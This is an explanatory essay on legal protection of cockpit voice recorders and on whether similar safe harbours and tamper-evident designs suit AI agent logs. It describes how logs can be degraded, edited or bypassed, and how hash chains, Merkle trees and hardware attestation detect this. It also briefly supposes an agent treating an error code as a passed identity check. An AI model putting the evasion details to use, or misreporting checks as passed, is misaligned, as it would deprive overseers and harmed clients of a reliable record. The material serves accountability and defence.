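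In 1984 Parliament turned the agreement into law. Prosecutors could not use CVR recordings as evidence against crew members, and employers could not use them to discipline crew. After later changes, a court could still allow a recording in a civil case, unless the case was against a crew member. Passengers suing an airline could therefore use one, while pilots kept the protection they cared about most.

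### The promise American pilots thought they had

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required cockpit voice recorders in 1964. During the rulemaking, some people asked it to ban every use of the recordings except accident investigation. The FAA replied that it could not bind the courts, and promised only that it would not itself use the recordings to punish pilots. That promise is now part of its regulations, which bar it from using a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence.

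Pilots nevertheless came to believe that the tapes were for safety only. Johnson told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that this was a reasonable belief in 1964, and that pilots felt betrayed when lawyers began playing recordings to juries. ALPA has never objected to investigators hearing them. But the belief was the pilots' own, and the agency that wrote the rule had said publicly that it couldn't provide the restriction they wanted.

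For years, the NTSB published a transcript of the relevant parts and kept the sound private. Congress wrote this practice into law in 1982, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, might otherwise have forced the NTSB to release the audio. But the NTSB returned the tape to the airline when it had finished with the recorder, and the law didn't stop a court from ordering the airline to hand it over. Before 1990, Johnson said, people suing an airline got the recording almost automatically.

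Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed while taking off from Dallas in August 1988, killing 14 people. The crew had not set the flaps for takeoff, and the CVR had recorded them chatting with a flight attendant while they waited. After the NTSB finished its investigation, a Texas court ordered Delta to give the recording to a local television station, and it was then broadcast locally and nationally.

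Congress responded in 1990 by restricting how courts could release recordings. ALPA had drafted a complete ban on using them in lawsuits, but Johnson said this was "too big of a bite" for Congress. The union instead sought conditions for release so strict that judges would rarely find them met.

### How a lawyer gets a cockpit recording

The American restrictions are in two parts of the federal code. Section 1114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings but requires it to publish whatever parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or with its other factual reports. The NTSB may also refer to the recording in safety recommendations.

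Section 1154 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* covers lawsuits. A person who wants the recording has to go through these steps:

1. Ask the court. The usual right to demand evidence from the other side doesn't extend to the recording.
2. Wait while the judge listens to it in private.
3. Satisfy the judge that the available transcript doesn't give enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording is necessary for one.
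4. Accept a protective order, which limits the recording to that case and to people who need it.
5. If the recording becomes evidence at trial, accept that the court will seal it so that nobody can use it for anything else.

The same section bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. Investigators can therefore write frankly about causes without supplying evidence to either side.

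Step 3 stops very few people in practice. Johnson told the National Transportation Safety Board that judges had released all or nearly all of the recording in every major accident case he knew of. He put the number of cases at perhaps six or seven in the previous five years. He had modelled the conditions on the protection of classified information, and he admitted he had been wrong about how judges would apply them.

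The lawsuits over USAir Flight 427 help explain why. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board, and the families sued in both federal and state courts. Michael Demetrio, a lawyer for the families, pointed out that USAir and Boeing had relied heavily on the recording in their own submissions to the NTSB. The families' experts could hardly respond to that analysis without hearing the recording themselves. One member of the group that transcribed it had also testified that the group didn't fully agree about what they heard.

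USAir and ALPA opposed releasing the recording, arguing that the families already had the transcript and that an engineer could separate the mechanical sounds from the voices. Both judges ruled against them. The federal judge removed some of the crew's more emotional remarks, while the state judge released everything. In a later case, over a crash at Little Rock, the judge heard several sounds that were missing from the transcript, and found that it couldn't convey the crew's tone of voice.

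USAir's lawyer, Mark Dombroff, said the recordings usually helped the airlines he defended, because they showed skilled pilots doing their jobs well. He still argued against releasing them, partly because of the pilots' concerns about privacy and the airline's relationship with its pilots. So an airline may fight to keep a record out of court even when it would help the airline's defense, if employees would resent the disclosure. Dombroff may also overestimate how often the tapes help, because he said that cases with damaging recordings tend to settle quickly, without an argument over releasing the tape.

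The 1990 law has worked much better against publicity. Neither Johnson nor the NTSB's lawyer knew of any cockpit recording that had leaked from an American court since then. Demetrio said he kept his copies in a safe. Pilots had feared both that lawyers would use the tapes and that television would broadcast them, and the law dealt with only the second fear.

### The international test, and two countries that apply it differently

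American legal limits on releasing cockpit recordings do not apply abroad. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The NTSB gave the recording to the Colombian authorities, who were running the investigation, and it later aired on the American television programme *Dateline*. The NTSB's lawyer did not think anyone had broken an American law. Another NTSB official said accidents had destroyed about 250 airliners worldwide in the previous ten years, and asked Johnson how many other recordings had leaked. Johnson knew there were some but couldn't give a number.

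The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. Under paragraph 5.12, the country running an investigation should not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records for purposes other than the investigation. A competent authority, often a court, can allow disclosure if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to this investigation and future ones. ICAO cannot punish a country that ignores the rule.

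Britain applied the test strictly. Ken Smart, head of its Air Accidents Investigation Branch, told the National Transportation Safety Board that disclosing a cockpit recording without the High Court's permission was a crime, and that the same test covered civil and criminal cases. He said that whenever someone asked the court for a recording, the transport department, the aviation regulator, the airlines and the pilots' association all submitted evidence about the harm disclosure would do.

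Between the early 1980s and 2004, people asked for cockpit recordings only three times, and not at all in the last eight or nine years. Smart thought early refusals had discouraged lawyers from trying. It probably also mattered that British investigators kept the original recording from any significant accident and gave the airline back an erased or blank tape, so lawyers had nothing to demand from the airline.

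Canadian judges have given more weight to the needs of a trial. Air France Flight 358 landed at Toronto in a severe thunderstorm in August 2005. The law firm Alexander Holburn's *Court Orders Production of Cockpit Voice Recording* says the plane touched down almost halfway along a 9,000-foot runway and took 17 more seconds to fully deploy its reverse thrusters. It ran into a ravine and burned. Everyone survived, but some passengers were seriously injured.

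About 300 people joined a class action, and Air France and its insurers sued separately. NAV Canada, the company that runs air traffic control, was a defendant in both cases. It blamed the pilots and asked for the cockpit recording, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada held and refused to hand over. Canadian law makes such recordings privileged, but a judge can release one if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege.

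The judge listened to the recording and ordered its release for use in the lawsuits only. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Société Air France v. NAV Canada* (2010) upheld this part of the order and reviewed the reasons for it:

- The conversation between the pilots was central to the case, and the recording was highly reliable.
- Investigators had already used it to refresh the pilots' memories, which might not have been good enough without it.
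- It contained nothing personal or disturbing, and nobody was trying to prosecute or discipline the pilots.
- One pilot agreed to the release. The other took no position, and neither did Air France.

The Safety Board warned that pilots would trust it less and tell its investigators less. The Court of Appeal for Ontario agreed with the judge that this was speculation. The Board had not, for example, shown that pilots cooperated less after earlier disclosures. This would be hard to measure, since nobody knows what a silent pilot would have said. But Canadian courts had released recordings before, so the Board could have looked for a change and reported what it found.

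The Board also argued that judges should release recordings only in rare or exceptional cases, or to prevent a miscarriage of justice. The court rejected both tests because neither was in the statute.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the same law in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), after an Air Canada flight struck the ground while landing in snow at Halifax. This time Airbus, the manufacturer, wanted the recording for its defence and for its claims against other parties. The court upheld the release by seven to two. The majority stressed that recordings are secret by default. A party must show that it needs the recording and can't get the evidence elsewhere, and it isn't enough that a recording is more reliable than memory.

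In both Canadian cases, a company that passengers were suing asked for the recording. Keeping it secret would have protected the pilots but might have harmed another defendant.

### Routine flight data and voluntary reports

Airlines also learn from ordinary flights. In a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline downloads flight data, removes details that identify the crew, and looks for trends, such as many crews approaching a particular airport too fast.

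FOQA is voluntary, so airlines and unions could refuse to take part until they were satisfied with the rules. James Whitlow, an FAA lawyer, told the National Transportation Safety Board that the agency wanted to encourage participation. The FAA therefore may not use data from an approved programme to punish anyone, unless the data reveals a crime or intentional misconduct. This protection does not cover flight recorder data from outside a programme.

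The exceptions matter because some conduct is too dangerous to ignore. Whitlow described a case from about 25 years earlier in which a mechanic found damage suggesting that a pilot had rolled an FAA aircraft right over in flight for no good reason. In the version he put to the hearing, the flight data recorder could show the roll but not who was flying.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does something similar for people's accounts of their own mistakes. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. FAA regulations bar the use of these reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a penalty, provided the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found another violation by the same pilot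 in the past five years.

Section 1114 of the U.S. Code also requires the NTSB to keep voluntarily provided safety information secret if it is unrelated to an accident or incident investigation and if disclosure would discourage people from providing more.

These protections go further than those for cockpit voice recordings, but they cover information that matters less to injured people. Protecting a pilot's report that the crew nearly landed on the wrong runway doesn't deprive any passenger of evidence, because nobody was hurt. ASRS protection ends once there is an accident.

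### The dispute over cameras in the cockpit

The NTSB has wanted cockpit image recorders since at least 2000. That year, at the NTSB's request, Congress extended the law on voice recordings to cover video. The agency had argued that pilots would be less likely to accept video without legal protection.

Investigators sometimes need information that neither of the existing recorders captures well. A flight data recorder may show that a control moved but not which pilot moved it, and it may not show what a display looked like to the crew. Some small turbine aircraft had no flight data recorder, and a single camera facing the instruments could capture many of the readings that one would record. In July 2004 a French parliamentary report on a Boeing 737 crash recommended filming the instrument panels of large airliners, for use only in accident investigations.

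Video could also clear pilots. Demetrio recalled that an expert in the Flight 427 litigation claimed from the voice recording that the captain had been reading a newspaper during the approach, and even named the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Video would have shown whether he was reading.

Vernon Ellingstad, an NTSB official, questioned whether pilots had any special claim to privacy, since cameras film bank clerks and shop workers all day. Johnson replied that those cameras were there to catch criminals. That answer was not very convincing, because the cameras film the staff too.

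The pilots had better arguments against cockpit video. Courts had released the voice recording in every major case, so the pilots expected lawyers to get the video too. Johnson said that pictures of a crew's last moments would set off a "feeding frenzy" among lawyers seeking damages for pain and suffering. Dombroff agreed and warned that video could have an unfair emotional effect on juries. If a recording leaked abroad, American law could not stop people from copying it online indefinitely.

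Images can also mislead. Pilots often touch a switch without pressing it while reading through a checklist, and a camera might not show the difference. ALPA preferred recording more readings from the aircraft and expanding FOQA, which it thought would prevent more accidents with less intrusion.

Johnson suggested that the recorder encrypt its images. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would hold the only key, and the law would forbid it to release them. Foreign investigators could come to Washington to watch the video or use a written description. An FAA official at the NTSB hearing asked whether the United States would accept the same arrangement if a French airliner crashed on U.S. soil and France held the key. Johnson conceded that it might have to. Demetrio objected to any plan that would permanently keep a recording from the people suing.

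The pilots also wanted protection before any requirement to install cameras. But the NTSB's Carol Carmody, who chaired the hearing, said the United States would struggle to persuade ICAO to adopt international protections until the FAA had issued a rule.

The FAA has not required image recorders in airliners, though the NTSB has repeatedly recommended them, including after a cargo jet crashed in Texas in 2019. Until 2018, the NTSB could release only a written description of what a cockpit video showed. Congress then amended Section 1114 of the U.S. Code to require the agency to publish any still image it considers relevant, after protecting information that readily identifies anyone, including the dead. Because Congress can loosen restrictions later, pilots have good reason to be wary of accepting cameras in return for today's protections.

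### Would a similar bargain work for agent logs?

A safe harbour is a rule that spares people some legal consequence if they meet its conditions. For AI agents, one could bar courts or regulators from using a company's log against it if the company had kept a full log and shared it with safety investigators. Supporters could argue that companies would then record and admit more, and that everyone would learn from their failures.

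The 2026 SAFE proposal for reporting AI incidents reportedly has no safe harbour. If so, a company that reported an incident would have less assurance about how others might use the report than a pilot has when reporting a mistake to NASA.

Whether companies need such an assurance depends on whether they can choose not to record. Pilots complained about CVRs for decades but kept flying with them because the law required the recorders. The accounting firm in the earlier example, however, can leave message recording off. FOQA is therefore a closer precedent than the CVR, at least where no law requires an agent log.

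In the example, the firm preferred to have no log because one that its clients could demand would double its expected payments. If a safe harbour stopped anyone from using the log in court, those payments would not rise and the firm would gain the operating benefit, so it would record. Its clients would be no worse off than if it had kept no log.

But if the firm had to keep a log, the same safe harbour would halve what its clients could expect to recover, without making the firm any more careful. The developer would also lose evidence that would usually clear it. So the case for barring logs from court is strongest when recording is voluntary, and much weaker when the law requires it.

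Aviation can restrict cockpit recordings partly because crash victims have other evidence, including the published transcript, flight data, radar and wreckage. A client whose money went to a fraudster may have little besides the bank statement, which looks the same whoever was at fault. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They doubt that courts can trace the evidence to the right person without new infrastructure, and propose a legal registry for agents. Barring agents' logs from court would make that tracing harder.

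A deployer is also different from a pilot. Pilots don't choose the recorder, don't profit from the flight as an owner does, and can lose their careers over one recorded sentence. The accounting firm chose the agent, wrote its instructions and earns money from its work. Protecting the firm the way Australian law protects pilots would be hard to justify to the client who lost $5 million.

The firm's employees have a stronger claim to protection. An employee who approves payments and knows that a manager will read every click and comment may stop writing down doubts about an invoice, or raise them by phone instead. A rule based on the Australian law would stop the firm from using the log to discipline the employee, but would let the client use it against the firm. It would need an exception for intentional misconduct, as FOQA has, because an employee might have helped the fraudster.

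An employer could promise part of this on its own. ALPA had already negotiated contracts that limited how airlines used cockpit recordings. But the promise would bind only the employer, so a court could still order the log's release.

A private agreement would not keep a log from the government either. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A developer facing such a case has reason to worry about its internal records of agents misbehaving, whatever its contracts with customers say. Only a legislature could limit how the state uses those records, and it would have to decide whether the information gained was worth losing some cases.

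In aviation, the NTSB takes the cockpit recording, works out what happened and publishes its findings, so the public learns from the accident even though the recording itself is kept secret. If a law kept agent logs out of court without giving them to an independent investigator, only the company would learn from them. Any safe harbour should therefore require the company to give an investigator the full log, and the investigator to publish its findings.

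A narrower protection for reports of near misses would disadvantage injured people less. Suppose the accounting firm's agent treats an error code as a successful identity check, but an employee notices and stops the payment. Nobody has lost money, and the firm could file a report to warn others that use the same model. As with ASRS, the protection could cover the report and end if an accident happened. The firm would still have to produce the underlying log in a later lawsuit.

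Even this could hurt some victims. If the agent had made the same mistake 30 times before the $5 million payment, the 30 reports would be excellent proof that the firm knew about the problem. A client who couldn't use them would have to find the earlier mistakes in the log, and could do that only if the firm had kept it.

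## Degradation: keeping a log that proves little

A company that worries about what its log might prove can keep a degraded log that proves less, rather than a full log or none. Companies sometimes degrade their logs on purpose, but often they picked the design for some other reason or never looked at the settings.

The accounting firm in the earlier example shows why a log that proves little is tempting. A full log costs the firm $20,000 a year net. Suppose a thin log gives the engineers $6,000 of the usual $10,000 operating benefit and never helps anyone prove who was at fault. The firm is then $6,000 a year better off than with no log, and it can truthfully tell clients that it logs every payment its agent makes.

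### What counts as degradation

Refusing or failing to log leaves no record at all. Boeing required staff to create a removal record if they opened a new 737's door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers opened one without creating the record, and someone later closed it without the four bolts that secure it. No one investigators asked said they knew who had opened the plug, though even a degraded record would have shown that someone had.

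Degradation usually happens through a setting that someone chose long before any dispute. Deleting a log after a client complains is different, because by then the company knows who wants the log and why. A 30-day deletion schedule can do both, since a firm that leaves it running after a complaint arrives is then destroying evidence.

Anyone who keeps a log also has legitimate reasons to leave things out, since storage costs money and some data would harm people if it leaked. One test is whether the log leaves out more than those reasons require. A shop can protect its customers by removing card numbers from its agent's messages, and it loses almost nothing that a refund dispute would need. If it deletes whole messages because some contain card numbers, it loses far more than privacy requires.

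### The forms it takes

| Form | What an agent log loses | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Any mistake that surfaces after the deadline | Storage costs, privacy law |
| Overwriting | The oldest entries, sooner on busy days | A fixed amount of storage |
| Sampling | Most individual requests | A sample is enough to measure speed and error rates |
| Missing fields | Details such as the model version or a tool call's arguments | Engineers didn't need them |
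| Summaries in place of raw records | The words the model read and wrote | Raw messages are long and personal |
| Records split among companies | The links between one company's entries and another's | Each company logs its own systems |
| Records the keeper can edit | Assurance that nobody changed an entry | Ordinary databases allow edits |

Most of these choices look reasonable to an engineer. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a 2026 tutorial for people who handle electronic evidence, gives the example of logging one request in 100, which is sensible for monitoring a system but "ruinous" as evidence. If a fraudulent payment involved five requests and the software sampled each one independently, the log would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one of them.

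The tutorial also mentions storing a hash of a prompt, a short fingerprint calculated from its text, instead of the prompt itself. If someone else has kept a copy of the prompt, the hash can confirm that the copy is genuine. Without a copy, nobody can work out from the hash what the prompt said.

The parts of a split record also expire at different times. Suppose the developer deletes its data after 30 days, the service that checks bank accounts deletes its data after 90 days, and the firm deletes its data after a year. A client who discovers a fraud after four months can then get only the firm's part. Under a zero data retention contract, the developer would never have kept its part.

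### Two hours of cockpit sound

On 5 January 2024, the door plug that Boeing's staff had closed without bolts blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) held two hours of sound and kept running on the ground.

Alaska Airlines' manual told pilots to pull the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as they had secured the aircraft, but the crew didn't. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said about two hours had passed by the time maintenance staff tried to save the recording, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). The recorder had already recorded over the flight.

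Investigators could still establish why the plug came off. But the captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other on the interphone, and the NTSB couldn't determine whether the noise of rushing air fully explained why. So it couldn't tell whether to recommend new equipment, a new procedure or more training. It blamed the loss of the recording on ineffective airline procedures, and nothing in its account suggests that the crew wanted to lose it. Alaska has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers share responsibility for saving recordings.

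Airlines had long known about the problem. In 2002 the NTSB asked for a rule requiring crews to switch off the CVR after any reportable event. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 2003 with a notice advising airlines to add this step to their checklists, and in 2016 it published guidance that recommended such procedures but didn't require them. Crews kept losing recordings, and the NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio, including the one into the Alaska accident. Ten of the 22 concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be.

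### The pilots' case against 25 hours

If a cockpit voice recorder stores more hours, preserving the recording of an incident doesn't depend on someone remembering to pull the circuit breaker before it is overwritten. In December 2023 the FAA proposed raising the minimum recording time on new aircraft from two hours to 25. It received 114 comments, and 37 of them raised pilots' privacy.

Pilots already distrusted recordings because courts and broadcasters had obtained them. According to the FAA, some now worried that 25-hour recordings would expose the crews of earlier flights, unrelated to an accident, to scrutiny. Others expected pilots to censor themselves if an employer might misread a casual remark, which could weaken teamwork. The Independent Pilots Association said that some countries used recordings to prosecute crews. The Teamsters union wanted investigators to use recordings only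 if they couldn't get an account directly from the crew, according to View from the Wing's *Exposed*, which is openly hostile to the union's filing.

The Air Line Pilots Association made the narrower objection that the law binds the NTSB but "does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing that information", according to One Mile at a Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*.

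The FAA pointed to its existing promise not to use recordings to punish pilots, and said nobody had reported it misusing or leaking one. It also said it has no power over a recording once it returns the CVR to the airline, and told pilots to take those concerns to the airlines. That left the Air Line Pilots Association's complaint unanswered. But a two-hour limit protects privacy poorly, because it erases near misses along with private conversations and still leaves the last two hours before a fatal crash exposed. Restricting how airlines may use the recordings would address the complaint more directly.

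Congress took most of the decision out of the FAA's hands in May 2024 by writing the requirement for airliners into law. The FAA issued its own rule on 2 February 2026, and the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* sets out the deadlines:

- Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour CVR.
- Aircraft of at least 27,000 kg with 29 or fewer passenger seats must have one if they are built on or after 2 February 2027 and already need a CVR.
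- Lighter aircraft outside airline service must have one if they are built on or after 2 February 2029 and already need a CVR.
- Existing airliners must have one by 16 May 2030.

Europe has required cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) on large new aircraft to hold 25 hours of audio since January 2021. The FAA found that a 25-hour CVR for a new aircraft costs between almost nothing and about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the CVR in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 even at the low end. Cost therefore reasonably explains why airlines have until 2030 to replace old units, but it is a weak explanation for why new airliners were fitted with two-hour recorders until 2025.

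### Five seconds before a crash

The event data recorder (EDR) in a car keeps a much shorter record. In 2004 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that EDRs save data from the eight seconds before a crash. In 2006, after manufacturers and others commented, it settled on five seconds, with two readings a second. It judged that this would be useful to investigators without overloading the EDR's processor.

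NHTSA hired researchers at Virginia Tech for the study that Congress ordered in 2015. NHTSA reports that they found five-second EDRs had missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used data from cars that researchers had equipped to record ordinary driving for much longer. Twenty seconds was enough to cover what drivers did before a crash in 90% of cases. For rear-end and road-departure crashes alone, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

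The low sampling rate also loses information. At 60 mph, a car travels 44 feet between readings half a second apart, and a driver can press and release the brake in that time. Taking ten readings a second reduces the gap to about nine feet.

In December 2024 NHTSA therefore required EDRs to record 20 seconds at ten readings a second, starting with cars built in September 2027. General Motors, which had already voluntarily extended the recording time of its newest EDRs to eight seconds, told the agency that eight was more than sufficient. SAE International, an engineers' association, said that the extra seconds would almost always show only ordinary driving.

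Manufacturers and suppliers also gave practical reasons for needing more time. During a crash, an EDR has to copy its readings from temporary to permanent memory. The crash may cut off the battery, so the copying has to be powered by a capacitor, which stores a small amount of electricity. More data takes longer to copy, so some EDRs would need larger capacitors, which might not fit on the existing circuit board or in its housing. The suppliers' association MEMA said that such changes might require new crash tests, and that companies normally finish a new car's software 18 months before production.

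The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, warned that a tight deadline might force some companies to switch off their event data recorders (EDRs) or stop recording optional items such as steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported longer recordings but also thought companies might disable EDRs. NHTSA said in 2024 that it did not share this concern, because many newer EDRs already had enough memory and power and one manufacturer had reported that most of its models had sufficient hardware.

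The carmakers' association, SAE International and Fiat Chrysler asked NHTSA to reconsider, and in May 2026 it did. The new schedule requires 25% of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars to comply from September 2028. The share rises by 25 percentage points a year to 100% on 1 September 2031. This time, NHTSA cited the risk that companies would disable EDRs as one of its reasons.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It argued that more than 99% of vehicles already had EDRs and that the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. Full compliance would now come more than ten years after Congress's original deadline for the rule. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers agreed that little extra memory was needed and called the delay a "failure of regulatory duty".

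NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost between 87 cents for a car that needed only new software and $2.20 for one that needed new hardware. It expected the delay to save the industry $36 million to $90 million in total. It couldn't quantify the safety benefits that the delay would postpone.

The companies' reasons are believable for older designs but less convincing for cars that need only new software. The phase-in doesn't require any of those cars to comply before September 2028. Its percentages also count only cars with an EDR, so a company could move closer to its target by disabling the EDR in the model that is hardest to bring into compliance.

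### Trucks that rest while they are moving

CVRs and EDRs lose information, but what they save is generally true. Tachographs are a worse case. They record how long a truck or bus driver has been at the wheel, so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. Tampering can make a tachograph show a rest break while the truck is moving.

The haulage company often gains from this. trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* explains that longer hours are more profitable, and reports a Dutch inspectorate's estimate that manipulation costs society up to €800 million a year. The obvious danger is that a driver falls asleep. A tampered tachograph can also leave out mileage, and *Do you feel lucky*, from the British engineering society SOE, points out that trucks may then miss their inspections and maintenance.

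A haulage company can profit from a false tachograph record on every trip, whereas a pilot or motorist has a reason to want evidence to disappear only if something goes wrong. The company also has the device in its own truck. The European Commission (2011) listed seals that failed to reveal tampering, along with weaknesses in encryption, among the reasons why tachographs were still open to fraud.

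Newer tachographs make lying harder by recording details that must agree with each other. They use satellites to log the truck's position at certain times of day, and the driver's personal card stores at least 56 days of activity, according to the European Commission's *Tachograph*. The latest version has stronger protection against tampering and automatically records border crossings, which can contradict a false claim that the truck was parked at the time. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* says that heavy vehicles registered in the EU must have this version to operate in other member states.

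An agent's log allows similar checks. If the accounting firm's log shows that its agent requested identity verification before a payment, the verification company should have a record of that request.

### One payment, logged in two ways

Suppose the firm's agent receives a $48,000 invoice from a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The agent checks the account and then asks an employee to approve the payment. Here is the same minute in two logs:

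| Time | Thin log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:52 | | Account check returns "no match" |
| 14:02:08 | | Approval screen opens, showing the supplier's name and the amount, with no warning |
| 14:02:11 | Employee 17 approves payment | Employee 17 clicks "approve" |
| 14:02:12 | Payment sent | $48,000 sent to the new account, with the bank's reference number |

Every entry in the thin log is true. The log shows that a human approved the payment, and the firm could cite it when telling the client that its staff review everything the agent does. The full log shows that the employee had the request on screen for three seconds, and that the screen didn't mention the failed check. This is bad for the firm but helps the employee, who looks solely responsible in the thin log.

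A long interval would prove less than a short one. An employee who takes three seconds can't have studied an invoice, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else.

In ComplexDiscovery's tutorial, an imaginary student argues that a company which logs the approver's name but not the elapsed time "has chosen" to be able to prove only the approval. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a programmer could easily save the click and not think to save when the screen opened. Recording that would take one more timestamp per approval.

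### A chain of three entries

Even a full log is weak evidence if the firm can secretly rewrite it. In a tamper-evident log, later changes leave signs that others can detect. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before it.

Write H for the function that calculates a fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, turns any amount of data into 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different result. For three entries, the software calculates:

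h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

With invented fingerprints of four characters, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account check returns "no match" | None | a41c |
| 2 | Employee 17 approves | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | $48,000 sent | 7be0 | d295 |

If a manager changes "no match" to "match" in entry 1, that entry's fingerprint changes, perhaps to 03f8, but entry 2 still contains a41c. If the manager deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 still refers to 7be0, and no remaining entry has that fingerprint. Swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

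The chain has two weak points. Nothing comes after entry 3, so a change to it would not conflict with any later entry. A manager who controls the whole log can also change entry 1 and recalculate everything that follows, producing a new chain without faults. To guard against this, the firm has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else. If it sends d295 to the client that evening, a rewritten log will end in a different fingerprint and the client will know.

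The client still won't know what the original entry contained, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text. The chain also won't reveal that the software left out an entry. If the firm doesn't log account checks, its chain contains only the approval and the payment and still passes every test, so the thin log above could be fully tamper-evident.

### A recorder built for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that combines a hash chain with a detailed record of each action. Every entry has fields for:

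1. the action that the model proposed;
2. the safety rules that the software applied, and their verdicts;
3. any human approval, including who gave it, when, and what prompt they saw;
4. the command that actually ran;
5. its effects;
6. the documents and data that the agent had used;
7. the versions of the code;
8. any other agent that had asked for the action.

The system leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces vary between models and developers may forbid customers to log them.

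It groups entries into batches, of 100 in the main tests, and combines their fingerprints in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its final fingerprint depends on every entry in the batch. The system links that fingerprint to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that the firm can't rewrite. The entries stay private. The firm can encrypt each one separately and give an auditor keys only to those in dispute.

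Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with synthetic logs of 10,000 events, at ten different positions. They added one layer of protection at a time:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With batches | With public fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
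| Show different people different logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of attempts that the system detected. It raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry. Two conflicting logs can each be internally consistent, so an outsider can expose them only by comparing them with something public.

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, so the perfect scores mostly confirm that the cryptography works as intended. The figures for time, storage and price are more informative. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, against 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. They estimated that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A company that keeps an editable log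 therefore can't easily claim that protecting it would be too expensive.

The system also made investigations easier. In a simulated attack, one question was which safety rule the software had applied to a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that entry.

But Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry to protect. A firm can also publish its fingerprints late, or lose the encrypted contents and be left with proof only that a log once existed. The approval field includes the time of approval, but the paper's description doesn't mention the time the prompt appeared. A firm that wanted to show how long its staff looked at the prompt would have to add that.

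### What hardware can add

A signed log shows which key signed it, but not what software was using the key. Suppose the accounting firm promised its client to use a particular audited model and then switched to a cheaper one. The firm's software could keep writing the old model's name in every entry, and the signatures and hashes would all be valid.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes checking the log against evidence from the computer's hardware. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores fingerprints of the software the machine loads at startup. The chip can sign a statement of these fingerprints, and an independent checker can compare them with the expected ones. In Sokolov's scheme, the signed statement also covers a fingerprint of the agent's recorded result and a random number the checker has just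 supplied. The firm therefore can't reuse an old statement or attach a genuine one to a different result.

Sokolov tried four cases. The checker accepted a correct, recent statement. It flagged a mismatch when the model's fingerprint changed, recognised an old statement as out of date, and rejected a forged result. But the experiment ran on software that imitates a TPM, and used a made-up fingerprint instead of a real model. It shows the steps fit together, but doesn't test the security of a real machine.

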